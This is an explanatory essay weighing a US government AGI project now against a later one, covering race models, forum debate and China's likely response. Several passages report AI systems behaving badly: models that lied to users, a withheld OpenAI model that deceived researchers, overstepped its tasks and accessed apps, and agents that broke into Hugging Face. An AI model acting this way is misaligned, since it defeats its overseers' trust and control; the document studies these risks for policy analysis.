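# A government AI project now or a better-motivated one later: which would mean less racing?

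## What is being compared: a government project now, a later one, or none

A national AGI project is a proposed programme in which a government would fund and direct the building of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across essentially all cognitive work. In the United States, the idea is usually named after the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that produced the first atomic bombs. Private companies build the most capable American models, and they compete with one another and with Chinese developers. That competition creates race dynamics, in which each developer has a reason to move faster and spend less on safety because a competitor might get there first. One hope is that a government project would replace several American developers with one and so relieve some of the pressure. The worry is that a government would start the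 project to beat China, and that a harsher rivalry between states would replace the one between firms.

Some people who worry that a government AI project would increase racing still expect one eventually, or would welcome one. They object only to founding it while the purpose is to win. Their case depends on comparing that project with a better one that does not exist and may never exist.

### The Commission's recommendation

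The best-known official version of the proposal is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which the Commission sent to the leaders of the Senate and the House on 19 November 2024. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to study the security implications of trade with China, and *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, an article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes it as well respected in Washington. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. They marked ten of their 32 recommendations as the most important, and the first of those ten was that Congress set up and pay for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

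The recommendation defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", but adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a higher target. A system that equals people in every domain is AGI in the ordinary sense, while one that beats the best person at everything is already on the way to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, argues that the interval between the two may be the best time to stop and check, because that is when AI first threatens human survival and when safety work is worth most. A programme whose stated goal extends through that interval gives its managers no obvious place to pause.

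The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission listed two actions for Congress. The first was broad multiyear contracting authority, with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The second was a "DX rating" for items in the AI supply chain. This is the Defense Department's highest priority rating, and suppliers must fill DX orders before all others. Neither action would merge or close any companies, and the Commission did not mention safety in either. The proposal resembles the Manhattan Project in urgency and scale but hardly at all in structure, since several rival laboratories could take the contracts and go on competing as before.

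Some supporters of a national effort reject the comparison with the Manhattan Project. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, accepts that American leadership in AGI is vital but argues that the Manhattan Project is too narrow a model and that the Apollo programme is a better template for mobilising the whole of society. A large government push can therefore happen without any mergers.

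The best-known early objection, *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, came a day after the report. Tegmark (2024), president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, wrote, "An AGI race is a suicide race." He argued that a system better than people at thinking in general would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself. In his view, nobody has a reliable way to control such a system or give it human goals, and developers in a race would have no time to find one and every incentive to hand decisions to the AI. The winner would then lose control along with everybody else. Tegmark wanted the United States to build "Tool AI" for industry, science, healthcare and defence instead.

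Tegmark overstates the agreement when he presents the premise about control as settled science. Davidson and Hadshar take the danger seriously but put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) below 10 per cent. Tegmark's argument is also broader than an opponent of this particular project needs, because it is an objection to any race to AGI. If racing is suicidal, it is suicidal for companies too, and for a later government project unless that project were willing to hold back until somebody had solved the control problem.

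### What counts as one project

A centralised project is the only project training the most capable models in a country or bloc. Davidson and Hadshar describe two ways to create one: merge all the existing projects, or shut down all but the leader. They use "western" to mean mostly the United States, because they assume there are no serious contenders outside the United States and China.

In the discussion below Davidson and Hadshar's post, one commenter argued that regulation strict enough to stop companies racing would already amount to centralisation, since a central authority would be deciding who may train which models, and when. The reply was that centralised means "there's just one project doing pre-training". Pre-training is the long, expensive first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, before developers adapt it to particular uses. Under this definition, a government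 can license every large training run without centralising AI development, as long as two or more developers still do the training. But development is centralised if one body pre-trains all the models, even if half a dozen companies then adapt and sell them. The definition reflects what Davidson and Hadshar fear most, which is sole control of an extremely powerful technology.

Soft nationalisation does not meet the test. The term covers government control of private AI companies through contracts, security rules and legal powers, without merging or owning them. A commenter on the same post thought this was the more likely future. The US government could invoke emergency powers or pass new laws, or an official could just visit a laboratory and ask the staff to keep the government informed. The commenter expected a real "Manhattan Project" to combine this kind of soft involvement with a lot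 of new money, all of it going into the existing race.

The Commission's contracts and priority ratings fit that description much better than they fit a merger. This weakens one of the main arguments for acting on the recommendation, because only a centralised project removes the competition between American developers, and Congress could carry out both of the Commission's listed actions without creating one.

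### Three options

A *project now* is one that the government founds soon, with beating China as its founding motive. A project's founding motive is the purpose that shows in its charter, leaders, budget and measures of success. For a fair comparison, the project now should be centralised, since otherwise it could not reduce domestic racing in the way its defenders expect.

A *later project* is also centralised, but the government founds it for some other reason. People usually have in mind a fear of losing control of AI, perhaps after a serious accident or clear evidence that advanced models deceive their developers.

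The remaining possibility is *no single project*, in which several companies continue developing AI. The result depends heavily on how they are regulated. If regulation is weak, competition determines how fast they move. Under strong regulation, the government might require safety tests, impose security standards and withhold permission for a training run until it is satisfied. Tegmark's preference, tool AI, falls at the strict end of this range, where the rules would prevent anyone from building AGI.

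Some writers doubt that companies can go on developing AI alone for long. *IV. The Project*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues from the history of the atomic bomb. People mocked the physicist Leo Szilard's early warnings. Scientists came round as experimental results accumulated, and the government acted once most of them believed a bomb was within reach. Aschenbrenner expects scientists, executives and officials to reach a similar consensus about AGI, which would lead the government to take charge. If he is right, having no single project is only temporary, and the choice is about when the project starts and what form it takes.

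Forethought accepts part of this reasoning. If centralisation is bound to happen, the note concedes, it is better to push for a good version sooner than later. But Davidson and Hadshar do not think it is bound to happen, for reasons that answer the main arguments in turn:

- Rising training costs favour fewer projects, though not necessarily one. Where revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, two developers can split the market and both still cover their costs.
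- A leading company might pull so far ahead that it could dominate everyone else, but the government could prevent this, for instance by making the leader sell rivals cheap access to models close to its best.
- Officials will want heavy involvement for security reasons, and defence contracts and public-private partnerships can give them that without a merger.

The concession favours an early start only for a good version of the project, and it is disputed whether a project founded to beat China would be one.

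The choice of alternative can change whether a government project now appears to reduce racing. Suppose, with invented figures, that we judge each option by how long the leading developer would hold back, after reaching human-level AI, to check that the next system is safe. Weakly regulated companies would wait one month, and strongly regulated companies five. A project now would wait three months because it would have no American rival close behind it, and a later project, founded out of fear of losing control, would wait nine. The project now therefore allows three times as long for safety work as weakly regulated companies would, but six months less than the later project. Two people could accept all these figures and still disagree about whether a government project "reduces racing" because they are comparing it with different alternatives.

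The example leaves out the fact that a government can't guarantee a better project later by waiting. If it waits, it gets the race between companies straight away, plus some chance of a better project afterwards. If it starts now, it gets a project focused on racing, plus some chance that the project's purpose changes along the way.

### The LessWrong thread

In late 2024, Akash Wasil asked a group of AI safety researchers and writers about that second gamble on LessWrong, an online forum where many people in the field debate. Wasil asked them to imagine that the US government pursued a "Manhattan Project for AGI", at first "primarily fuelled by a desire to beat China to AGI", but with some chance that its motivation would shift, for example if officials came to see misalignment as a serious problem. They were asked whether this would be better or worse than the current situation, or whether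 that would depend on other factors. Wasil's own impression was that it would be an improvement.

The alternative in the question was "the current situation", meaning companies racing under light regulation. That is the easiest alternative for a government project now to improve on, but the people who replied were still wary.

In *All of davekasten's Comments + Replies*, davekasten, a forum user who had worked on the AI policy plan *A Narrow Path*, chose (c), leaning towards (b), because of publicity. The original Manhattan Project was highly classified and had a deliberately dull name, whereas davekasten thought that openly announcing AGI as a priority at any cost would be a good way to start a race with China. Ironclad intelligence that China was already racing would have moved davekasten back towards (c). Davekasten also found it not at all clear whether an AGI project would be run by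 the kind of cautious national security officials who managed nuclear deterrence for decades or by the kind who ran Iran-Contra, the secret arms sales of the 1980s that funded a rebel war in Nicaragua. If a project's motive depends partly on who runs it, a charter cannot fully determine that motive.

Another participant doubted that the premise was coherent. A project meant to beat China would probably lack the one feature of the Manhattan Project that seemed attractive, a single research effort under government control. It would more likely consist of subsidies to industry, and the institutions built around them would continue the work even when it became dangerous. The Commission's two listed actions give this prediction some support. Someone else had once been more favourable to a national project because it would reduce domestic racing, but had grown nervous about the secrecy it would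 bring and now leaned towards thinking it bad under realistic assumptions. That participant also advised against the name, arguing that early choices of this kind are hard to reverse.

A later project was raised in the thread as an alternative to the one Wasil had described. Wasil asked for scenarios in which a later project would have different motivations. Wasil thought a project started in the prevailing mood would almost certainly aim to beat China, but was not convinced that waiting for the mood to change was wise. A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's post, who had been reading Wasil's thread, favoured waiting, at least for the time being. The commenter expected a government effort launched soon to go to a Trump appointee with no grasp of the dangers, and so opposed one for as long as that presidency lasted, which leaves a later project open.

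### Davidson and Hadshar's verdict

Davidson and Hadshar asked whether one western project would be better than several, and mainly concluded that nobody should be confident of the answer. The effect on racing with China could go either way. Their tentative best guess is that centralisation would do more harm than good because it concentrates power. They also think good and bad versions of either arrangement differ much more than one project differs from several, so they would rather people improve both arrangements than campaign for one of them.

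The verdict of "probably bad" is about the number of projects and says little directly about dates, but it rests on an assumption about motive. A commenter pointed out that the analysis seemed to assume a project to "beat China", when the aim might instead be to make the technology safe. The reply was that a safety aim would make a difference but was a lot less likely, given how much beat-China rhetoric there already was. The verdict therefore applies mainly to something like a project now. A later project with safer motives would avoid some of the criticism, but not the concern about power, because a single project would still have no competitor able to expose its misconduct.

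Davidson returned to the subject in a later comment, after several companies had released models that plainly lied to users and users had kept choosing them. This had made another participant less confident that customers would reward safer products. Davidson agreed but updated only slightly, and doubted that a default government-led project would do much better, though a well-designed one under responsible people could be far better. Other conversations had also made Davidson more worried about race dynamics. The comment concludes that two projects are probably better than either one or six. If that is right, a government would improve the situation by merging six developers into two, but it would be a mistake to then merge those two into one.

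## How much racing between companies would one project remove?

A single project would arguably end the domestic race, since its managers would have no domestic rivals and could hold a model back for as long as they thought wise. The benefit depends on how much danger the competition was causing and whether something milder than a merger would remove most of that danger.

### A model of the race

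*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the argument as a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

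A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. Dropping every precaution adds only one point to a team's score, which matters more when the teams' capabilities are closer together.

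Suppose two teams know everything about each other and have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level slightly below s − 0.4, and that level would be its chance of success. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The leader can therefore raise its safety to s = 0.4/e, the point at which the follower gains nothing by overtaking. With enmity at 1, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. With enmity at 0.5, its safety is 0.8 and the risk is 20 per cent. The leader wins in both cases, but with a smaller lead it could take fewer precautions, so the risk is greatest when the race is close.

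When none of the n teams knows any capabilities, even its own, each must weigh a better chance of winning against a higher risk of disaster if it wins. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, x, and chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a limit of 1, so weak teams take risks that strong teams avoid.

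With μ = 2, the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give the following risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams, more enmity and more information about capabilities all usually raise the risk. Information does so because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. But if skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, extra teams can make the race safer. With μ = 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and about 1 per cent for five, because only weak teams cut corners in that case and the best of five is seldom weak. And when skill matters little and enmity is low, two teams can be safer knowing each other's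 capability as well as their own than knowing only their own.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the most useful way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge. This supports a centralised project, but less strongly than it seems to. The formulas apply to two or more teams, but a lone team in the same set-up would choose total safety, since it has nobody to beat, and the risk would be zero. This result assumes that any team willing to go slowly can make its AI completely safe, whereas the usual worry about misalignment is that nobody yet knows how to do that at any speed. The model therefore measures only the danger that racing adds, and a single project would still face the rest.

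A merger at home would still leave teams abroad, so five American developers and one Chinese developer would become two teams. When nobody knows any team's capabilities, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so going from six teams to two would not reduce the risk if the merger also tripled enmity, say from 0.3 to 0.9. China's reaction, the subject of the next section, therefore matters as much as the number of American companies.

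Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that researchers knew almost nothing about any team's capabilities, including their own, because no one could tell how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test scores and sell their models to anyone, so the right-hand column of the table is probably the better guide. A secret government project would reduce what rivals know and might calm the race a little, but Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build the trust they need to reach agreements.

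### Do people behave this way?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants in a simplified race. In each round, players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised a player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

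The main predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent were no more careful than those facing 60 per cent, and players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's last move. An Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8 or 1.9 in the fullest versions of the analysis. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, but that effect was statistically significant in only one of those versions.

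Everyone in the experiment had an opponent, so it can't show how carefully a lone developer would behave. The losses were also private, whereas an AI disaster would hurt people outside the race. But the results do hint at where the pressure comes from. If people mostly copy a rival's recklessness, a rule that kept every developer from being reckless would relieve much of the pressure without merging the companies.

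A race also leaves less time for research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as the capability it can handle safely exceeds the capability it has reached. When the gap is about to close, the developer has to hold back, and competition makes that harder. Researchers in a hurry also spend less time with the models at each level of capability, so they learn less before the next level arrives. A single project could help with both problems, but only if it chose to go slowly. Forethought notes that a merger would pool the computing power of all the western developers, which by itself would speed up the work.

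### Fewer draws from the urn

Fewer projects might be safer even if none of them raced. A commenter on Forethought's note compared building an AGI to drawing from an urn of aligned and misaligned AIs. If each project has an independent 5 per cent risk of producing an AI that causes a catastrophe, the risk of at least one catastrophe is 14 per cent with three projects (1 − 0.95³) and 23 per cent with five.

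The argument assumes that a misaligned AI would do more harm than aligned ones could prevent. The commenter thought this likely because destroying is easier than protecting: people die easily, and engineered pandemics seem to favour the attacker. An aligned AI that arrived three months before a misaligned one would then be little protection. It would be better to build AIs rarely, inspect each one carefully, and use any aligned AI to improve the odds before building another.

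The figure of 23 per cent is too high if the projects would tend to fail together. American developers use similar training methods and hire from the same pool of researchers, so a hidden flaw in the standard method could affect all of them. If the risks were perfectly correlated, five projects would carry the same 5 per cent risk as one. For an intermediate case, suppose a 3 per cent risk is shared by all projects and the rest is specific to each. Three projects would then carry a risk of about 9 per cent and five about 13 per cent, so merging five into one would remove about 8 percentage points of risk instead of 18.

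Counting projects can also mislead, because the danger comes from each new system. One project that trained five generations of dangerous models would take the risk five times. A merger reduces that number only if the merged project builds fewer such systems than the companies would have built between them.

Davidson replied to the commenter that one good project might save the others. A company that solved alignment could publish its method. It could show by experiment that ordinary training produces power-seeking AI, which would push every developer to check for it. Or it could prove that safe development is profitable, leaving competitors without an excuse for neglecting safety. On this view, each extra project is also another chance of success. If five projects each had an independent 40 per cent chance of solving alignment, there would be a 92 per cent chance that at least one would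 succeed.

That only helps if the solution spreads, and the commenter doubted that companies would give valuable intellectual property to competitors. The commenter put the chance of making a real difference to catastrophic risk at 75 per cent for a published solution, 30 per cent for the experimental evidence and 20 per cent for the example of good practice. Another participant feared a misaligned system with no equal more than one surrounded by powerful aligned systems.

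Much of this disagreement is about timing. Davidson thought the good example would matter more than the bad one for the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI was superhuman and could design world-ending weapons. If so, the urn argument supports merging late more than merging now. Davidson wrote this around the end of 2024, though, so some of those years have already passed.

### What a merger would leave, and what it would lose

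Some racing would continue inside the project. Forethought expects its teams to compete, presumably for computing power, staff and credit. This rivalry should be milder than a race between companies, because the teams share a director who can tell them all to stop. The rivalry would be stronger if the government kept the old laboratories intact as divisions and promised the next big training run to whichever performed best.

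A merger also turns competition between designs into competition for one budget. A participant in the discussion of Forethought's note gave the example of nuclear fusion, where supporters of the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped reactor, won most government funding for about half a century and other designs went largely unexplored. Another participant blamed fusion's slow progress on a lack of suitable materials. If the first account is even partly right, an approach to alignment that a single project rejected early might not be pursued anywhere else.

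The larger possible loss is the race to the top, in which developers compete to be safer because customers, regulators or the public reward safety. Forethought describes several ways this could work. Companies have a motive to look for faults in one another's systems, to publish safety research so that they look more responsible, and to build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

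That proviso is the main problem, as users showed when they kept choosing capable models that lied to them. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, but users could see that fault. A seriously misaligned AI might behave well in everyday use. The commenter who proposed the urn guessed that fewer than 500 people could check a technical argument that one company's AI was aligned and another's was not. Davidson answered that most people would not need to check it, because they could rely on a regulator or a government institute that had. Races to the top may therefore need a competent public body as much as several companies.

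In September 2026 OpenAI showed that a company can hold back in the middle of a race. It confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). But Gangwar noted that OpenAI had been launching models at "breakneck speed", with GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more the week before. A company with three new models on sale loses little by withholding a fourth. OpenAI had also already trained the model, and a misaligned AI could do damage inside a company before any release. The decision is consistent with a race to the top, although fear of lawsuits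 or new laws would explain it just as well.

OpenAI had made a bigger sacrifice that summer by pausing its own training after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to adapt. The pause was a response to an accident, which makes it weaker evidence of safety competition than a pause to prevent one would have been.

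People inside the companies mostly describe competition as working against safety. In July 2026, senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. In a passage of *The Adolescence of Technology* that Lockwood quotes, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that the commercial race will make it "increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks". Anthropic sells itself partly on safety, so it has more to gain than most companies from a race to the top. Its chief executive still does not expect competition to solve the problem, which is a strong reason not to rely on it.

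### Slowing down without merging

Amodei's preferred answer in that passage is legislation. In the Armstrong model, a law requiring every team to take precautions of at least s = 0.9 would keep the risk of disaster to 10 per cent or less, however many teams there were and however much they disliked one another. The law would slow each team by about the same amount, so the most capable would still win. By comparison, merging five bitter rivals into two when everyone's capabilities are known lowers the risk from 67 to 42 per cent. But a real regulator can't measure a developer's safety level directly. It needs tests that detect dangerous behaviour and the power to act on the results, and an American regulator has no authority over Chinese developers.

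The law fell well short of this in 2026. Safety advocates had focused on modest measures such as transparency rules and controls on chip exports, which Amodei described in June as "not enough". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on the alternative, mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own position. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices that license American drivers. Kahn replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (2026) that plenty of industries do well under safety regulation. Trump rejected calls for regulation in September, but later that month he signed the White House Accord,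 a set of voluntary commitments with AI companies.

Companies could also agree among themselves to slow down, since each might be willing to wait if the others did. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down in favour of safety. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably in public the same day. Amodei recognised the legal difficulty and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver.

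Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, hoping to represent paying subscribers across the country. Huamani (2026) describes their case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and the subscribers argue that an agreement between the companies to progress more slowly than they would if they competed gives customers less for their money. They accept that a company may slow down by itself, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption, but they object to competitors privately agreeing to slow down.

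The suit's evidence of an agreement consists largely of public statements made on a single day, together with the employees' statement from July. A court may well decide that four executives endorsing the same idea does not amount to an agreement. But the suit can discourage cooperation even if it fails. A binding agreement would need details, such as how long to pause, which training runs to cover and how to check that everyone complied. The more of those details the companies settled, the more their arrangement would resemble the agreement the subscribers allege.

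An antitrust exemption from Congress would remove the danger, and some senators tried to add one to a defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The idea has opponents across the political spectrum. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to it. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at once, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it "a ruse" and proposed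 their own structure for safety talks.

Existing law may leave more room for cooperation than this dispute suggests. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that companies already have several ways to work together on safety, with different degrees of legal protection and oversight. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked experts in November how the law should treat competitors who agree that safety requires slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. One of the two answers it offered them was that no exemption is needed, because existing principles are already enough to identify genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation. The experts also considered whether regulators should give clearer guidance. That would probably be enough for companies to share test methods or warn one another about dangerous behaviour. An agreement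 to delay the next generation of models is much legally riskier, because it restricts what the companies compete on.

So Congress could lawfully create a project that abolished competition between American developers, while the developers can't be sure they may legally agree to a three-month pause. If the aim is only to let them slow down together, a narrow antitrust exemption or a compulsory test before each large training run is a much smaller step than a merger and does not concentrate power in one organisation. Both need a government willing to put safety ahead of speed at least some of the time. Without that willingness, a merged project would face no American competition, but the officials in charge of it would be the ones who had declined to slow the companies down.

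## How would China respond to a US government project?

A merged American project would still have a Chinese rival, and the pressure the project's managers felt to race would depend on how far ahead they were. They could stop for months to check a dangerous system if they had a long lead, but China might overtake them during the check if their lead was short. Forethought treats the size of this lead as the main influence on racing between the two countries, so China's response to the project would matter a lot.

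### Speeding up now to slow down later

The United States might reduce racing by moving faster. A single project that pooled several companies' computing power might reach human-level AI sooner than any of them would alone. If China got there no sooner than it otherwise would have, the US lead would grow, and the project could spend some of that lead on safety work before moving on to superintelligence. If China also sped up, the lead might stay the same or shrink.

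Suppose that American companies would reach human-level AI in 36 months and China in 42, and that a government project would shorten the American timeline by 12 months. These figures are invented.

| | US arrives | China arrives | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No project | Month 36 | Month 42 | 6 months |
| Project, no Chinese response | Month 24 | Month 42 | 18 months |
| Project, China speeds up by 6 months | Month 24 | Month 36 | 12 months |
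| Project, China speeds up by 12 months | Month 24 | Month 30 | 6 months |
| Project, China speeds up by 15 months | Month 24 | Month 27 | 3 months |

If China fully matches the American speed-up, the lead stays the same but both countries arrive a year earlier. China could even gain ground, as in the last row, if its government were quicker and more efficient than the US at centralising AI development, a possibility Forethought raises.

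The United States can delay superintelligence until China's arrival date without losing its lead. If China does not respond, that deadline is month 42 with or without a project. The project would then add no time overall, but it would move 12 months from before human-level AI to after it, when researchers could test the dangerous systems directly. That is a gain if safety work is worth most at that stage, as Forethought believes. But a partial Chinese response would bring the deadline forward to month 36, and a full response would bring it forward to month 30.

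The value of a lead also depends on how much of it the developer uses for safety work. If regulated companies had a six-month lead and used half of it, they would pause for three months. A project founded to beat China might use only a quarter of its lead, so it would need a 12-month lead to pause for as long, and a full Chinese response would cut that pause to six weeks. Forethought argues that leaders who had justified the project as a way to win would find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial time, even with a bigger lead.

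### Would one project be any faster?

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how much a national project could speed up AI development. In their peak years, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP and the Apollo programme 0.8 per cent, equivalent to about $122 billion and $244 billion in 2025. Berg and Ho calculated that a project with spending on Apollo's scale could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, which would be 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's and about two years ahead of the trend. The run would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the government could find that much, because developers already planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027 and officials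 could use emergency powers to give the project priority.

The money would add less than it appears to. Berg and Ho projected that, without any project, American buyers would spend an average of about $230 billion a year on AI hardware over the same period. On that projection, a budget the size of Apollo's would roughly match what companies were already on course to spend in 2026. Most of the gain would come from pooling everyone's chips in one organisation, which would give the largest developer four or five times as much computing power. When computing power for the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, that increase is worth roughly one year, the speed-up in the table above. The second year depends on government money and legal powers.

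A year's growth in computing power is not the same as a year's progress in AI. Berg and Ho point out that developers scale up through experiments and trial runs, which take time however many chips they have, and that GPT-4.5 took longer and far more work than expected. Forethought expects a central project to be more bureaucratic, and possibly less inventive because it would have fewer independent teams. One commenter on its note added that teams with the same computing power can progress at very different rates, because their speed depends on thousands of small decisions.

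In the example, suppose these frictions used up eight of the 12 months. The United States would then arrive in month 32, and a Chinese speed-up of six months would leave the United States four months ahead, a smaller lead than with no project. Another participant in the discussion guessed that centralising would still speed things up overall. Someone else replied that the effect on timing was unclear because a single project could stop to investigate a worrying result, such as early signs of an AI scheming against its developers. Such a pause would also shorten the lead, but the purpose of the lead is to allow time for it.

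China could also try to prevent the speed-up by disrupting the supply of chips. Berg and Ho's figures assume that Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, can keep supplying them. It might not be able to during a war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Forethought mentions a blockade of Taiwan as one way China might respond to centralisation.

### Capabilities and signals

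Chinese officials might respond to what a US project could build. Or they might respond to the decision to found it, before it had built anything, because the decision would persuade them that the US government considered AGI decisive and meant to get it first.

Forethought argued in a note that a central project would give China more reason to steal its models. A commenter replied that this compared a more capable project with less capable companies on the same date. The commenter argued that China would want a model with a given level of capability just as much whoever had built it, and that one well-guarded project would be harder to steal from. Centralisation would produce that level of capability sooner, but the commenter thought this should count as a separate effect.

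The reply was that a central project would give Chinese officials more reason to think that AGI was "the one thing that matters" and that the United States was out to dominate. One participant thought the "brute fact" of the government centralising everything would make China race and steal harder than if private companies had reached the same capabilities. The commenter found this plausible but noted that it assumes either that Chinese leaders judge the importance of AI by watching Americans or that they want to compete for competition's sake.

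The same commenter raised the alternative of a project founded for safety, which might send a different signal. If officials in Beijing respond to capabilities, a later project would alarm them just as much as one now, because its chips and engineers would be about as good or better. If they respond mainly to the signal, a safer founding motive could make a large difference, provided they believed in it. A charter would hardly be enough to convince them, since a government that wanted to dominate could write the same one. Seeing the project hold back a training run that it was able to carry out would be better evidence.

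### China as a fast follower

During a two-week trip to China, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, asked people what might make the country take AGI seriously. Most said they did not know. One suggestion was that a high-profile project led by the American state would do it fastest, especially if it explicitly aimed at American dominance. Todd concluded that calls for a "Manhattan Project" could easily backfire, and that anyone who wanted to preserve the American lead should keep quiet and hope that nothing changed. If the United States went ahead anyway, he thought it would need much stricter export controls. This is weak evidence, since it rests on one suggestion from conversations in which most people had no answer.

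Larks (2024), *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*, shared comments by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern that gave a similar picture. Gwern was interpreting a podcast by Steve Hsu, a physicist who has long predicted China's technological rise. In Gwern's account, China had no Manhattan Project and was not funding one. Its leaders were preoccupied with chips, Taiwan and an ageing population, and nobody would risk a billion dollars on one training run without their enthusiastic approval. They were content to let the Americans go first, then copy whatever worked and produce it more cheaply.

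Gwern had overstated China's indifference. A reader replied with the podcast's transcript, in which Hsu described national plans to build and power data centres and make the chips for them, and a "quiet confidence" that China would not fall far behind. Hsu then clarified that Chinese government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier, including in AGI and superintelligence. So the Chinese government did intend to compete, though it did not treat the matter as an emergency, and it could accelerate its plans if an American project gave it a reason to.

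Soon afterwards, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released two models that came close to the best American ones, which provided a test of Gwern's account. In the online discussion *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, one participant argued that the models were impressive but had not advanced the frontier, so they were compatible with a strategy of following. The same participant saw a huge gap between a few companies racing and a state investing on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but thought DeepSeek's success had made the Communist Party more interested in AGI. The lead mechanism hardly depends on whether a close follower is racing, because if China is three months behind, an American developer that stops for four months loses its lead either way.

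Gwern also asked what an American lead would be for. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, on Gwern's website, describes a scenario in which the United States reaches AGI first, and China declares a national emergency and has its own AGI a year later. During that year, Americans could try to cripple the Chinese programme with cyberattacks, seek international approval for air strikes, license the technology to China, or simply enjoy rapid growth. Gwern complains that supporters of racing do not say which they would choose.

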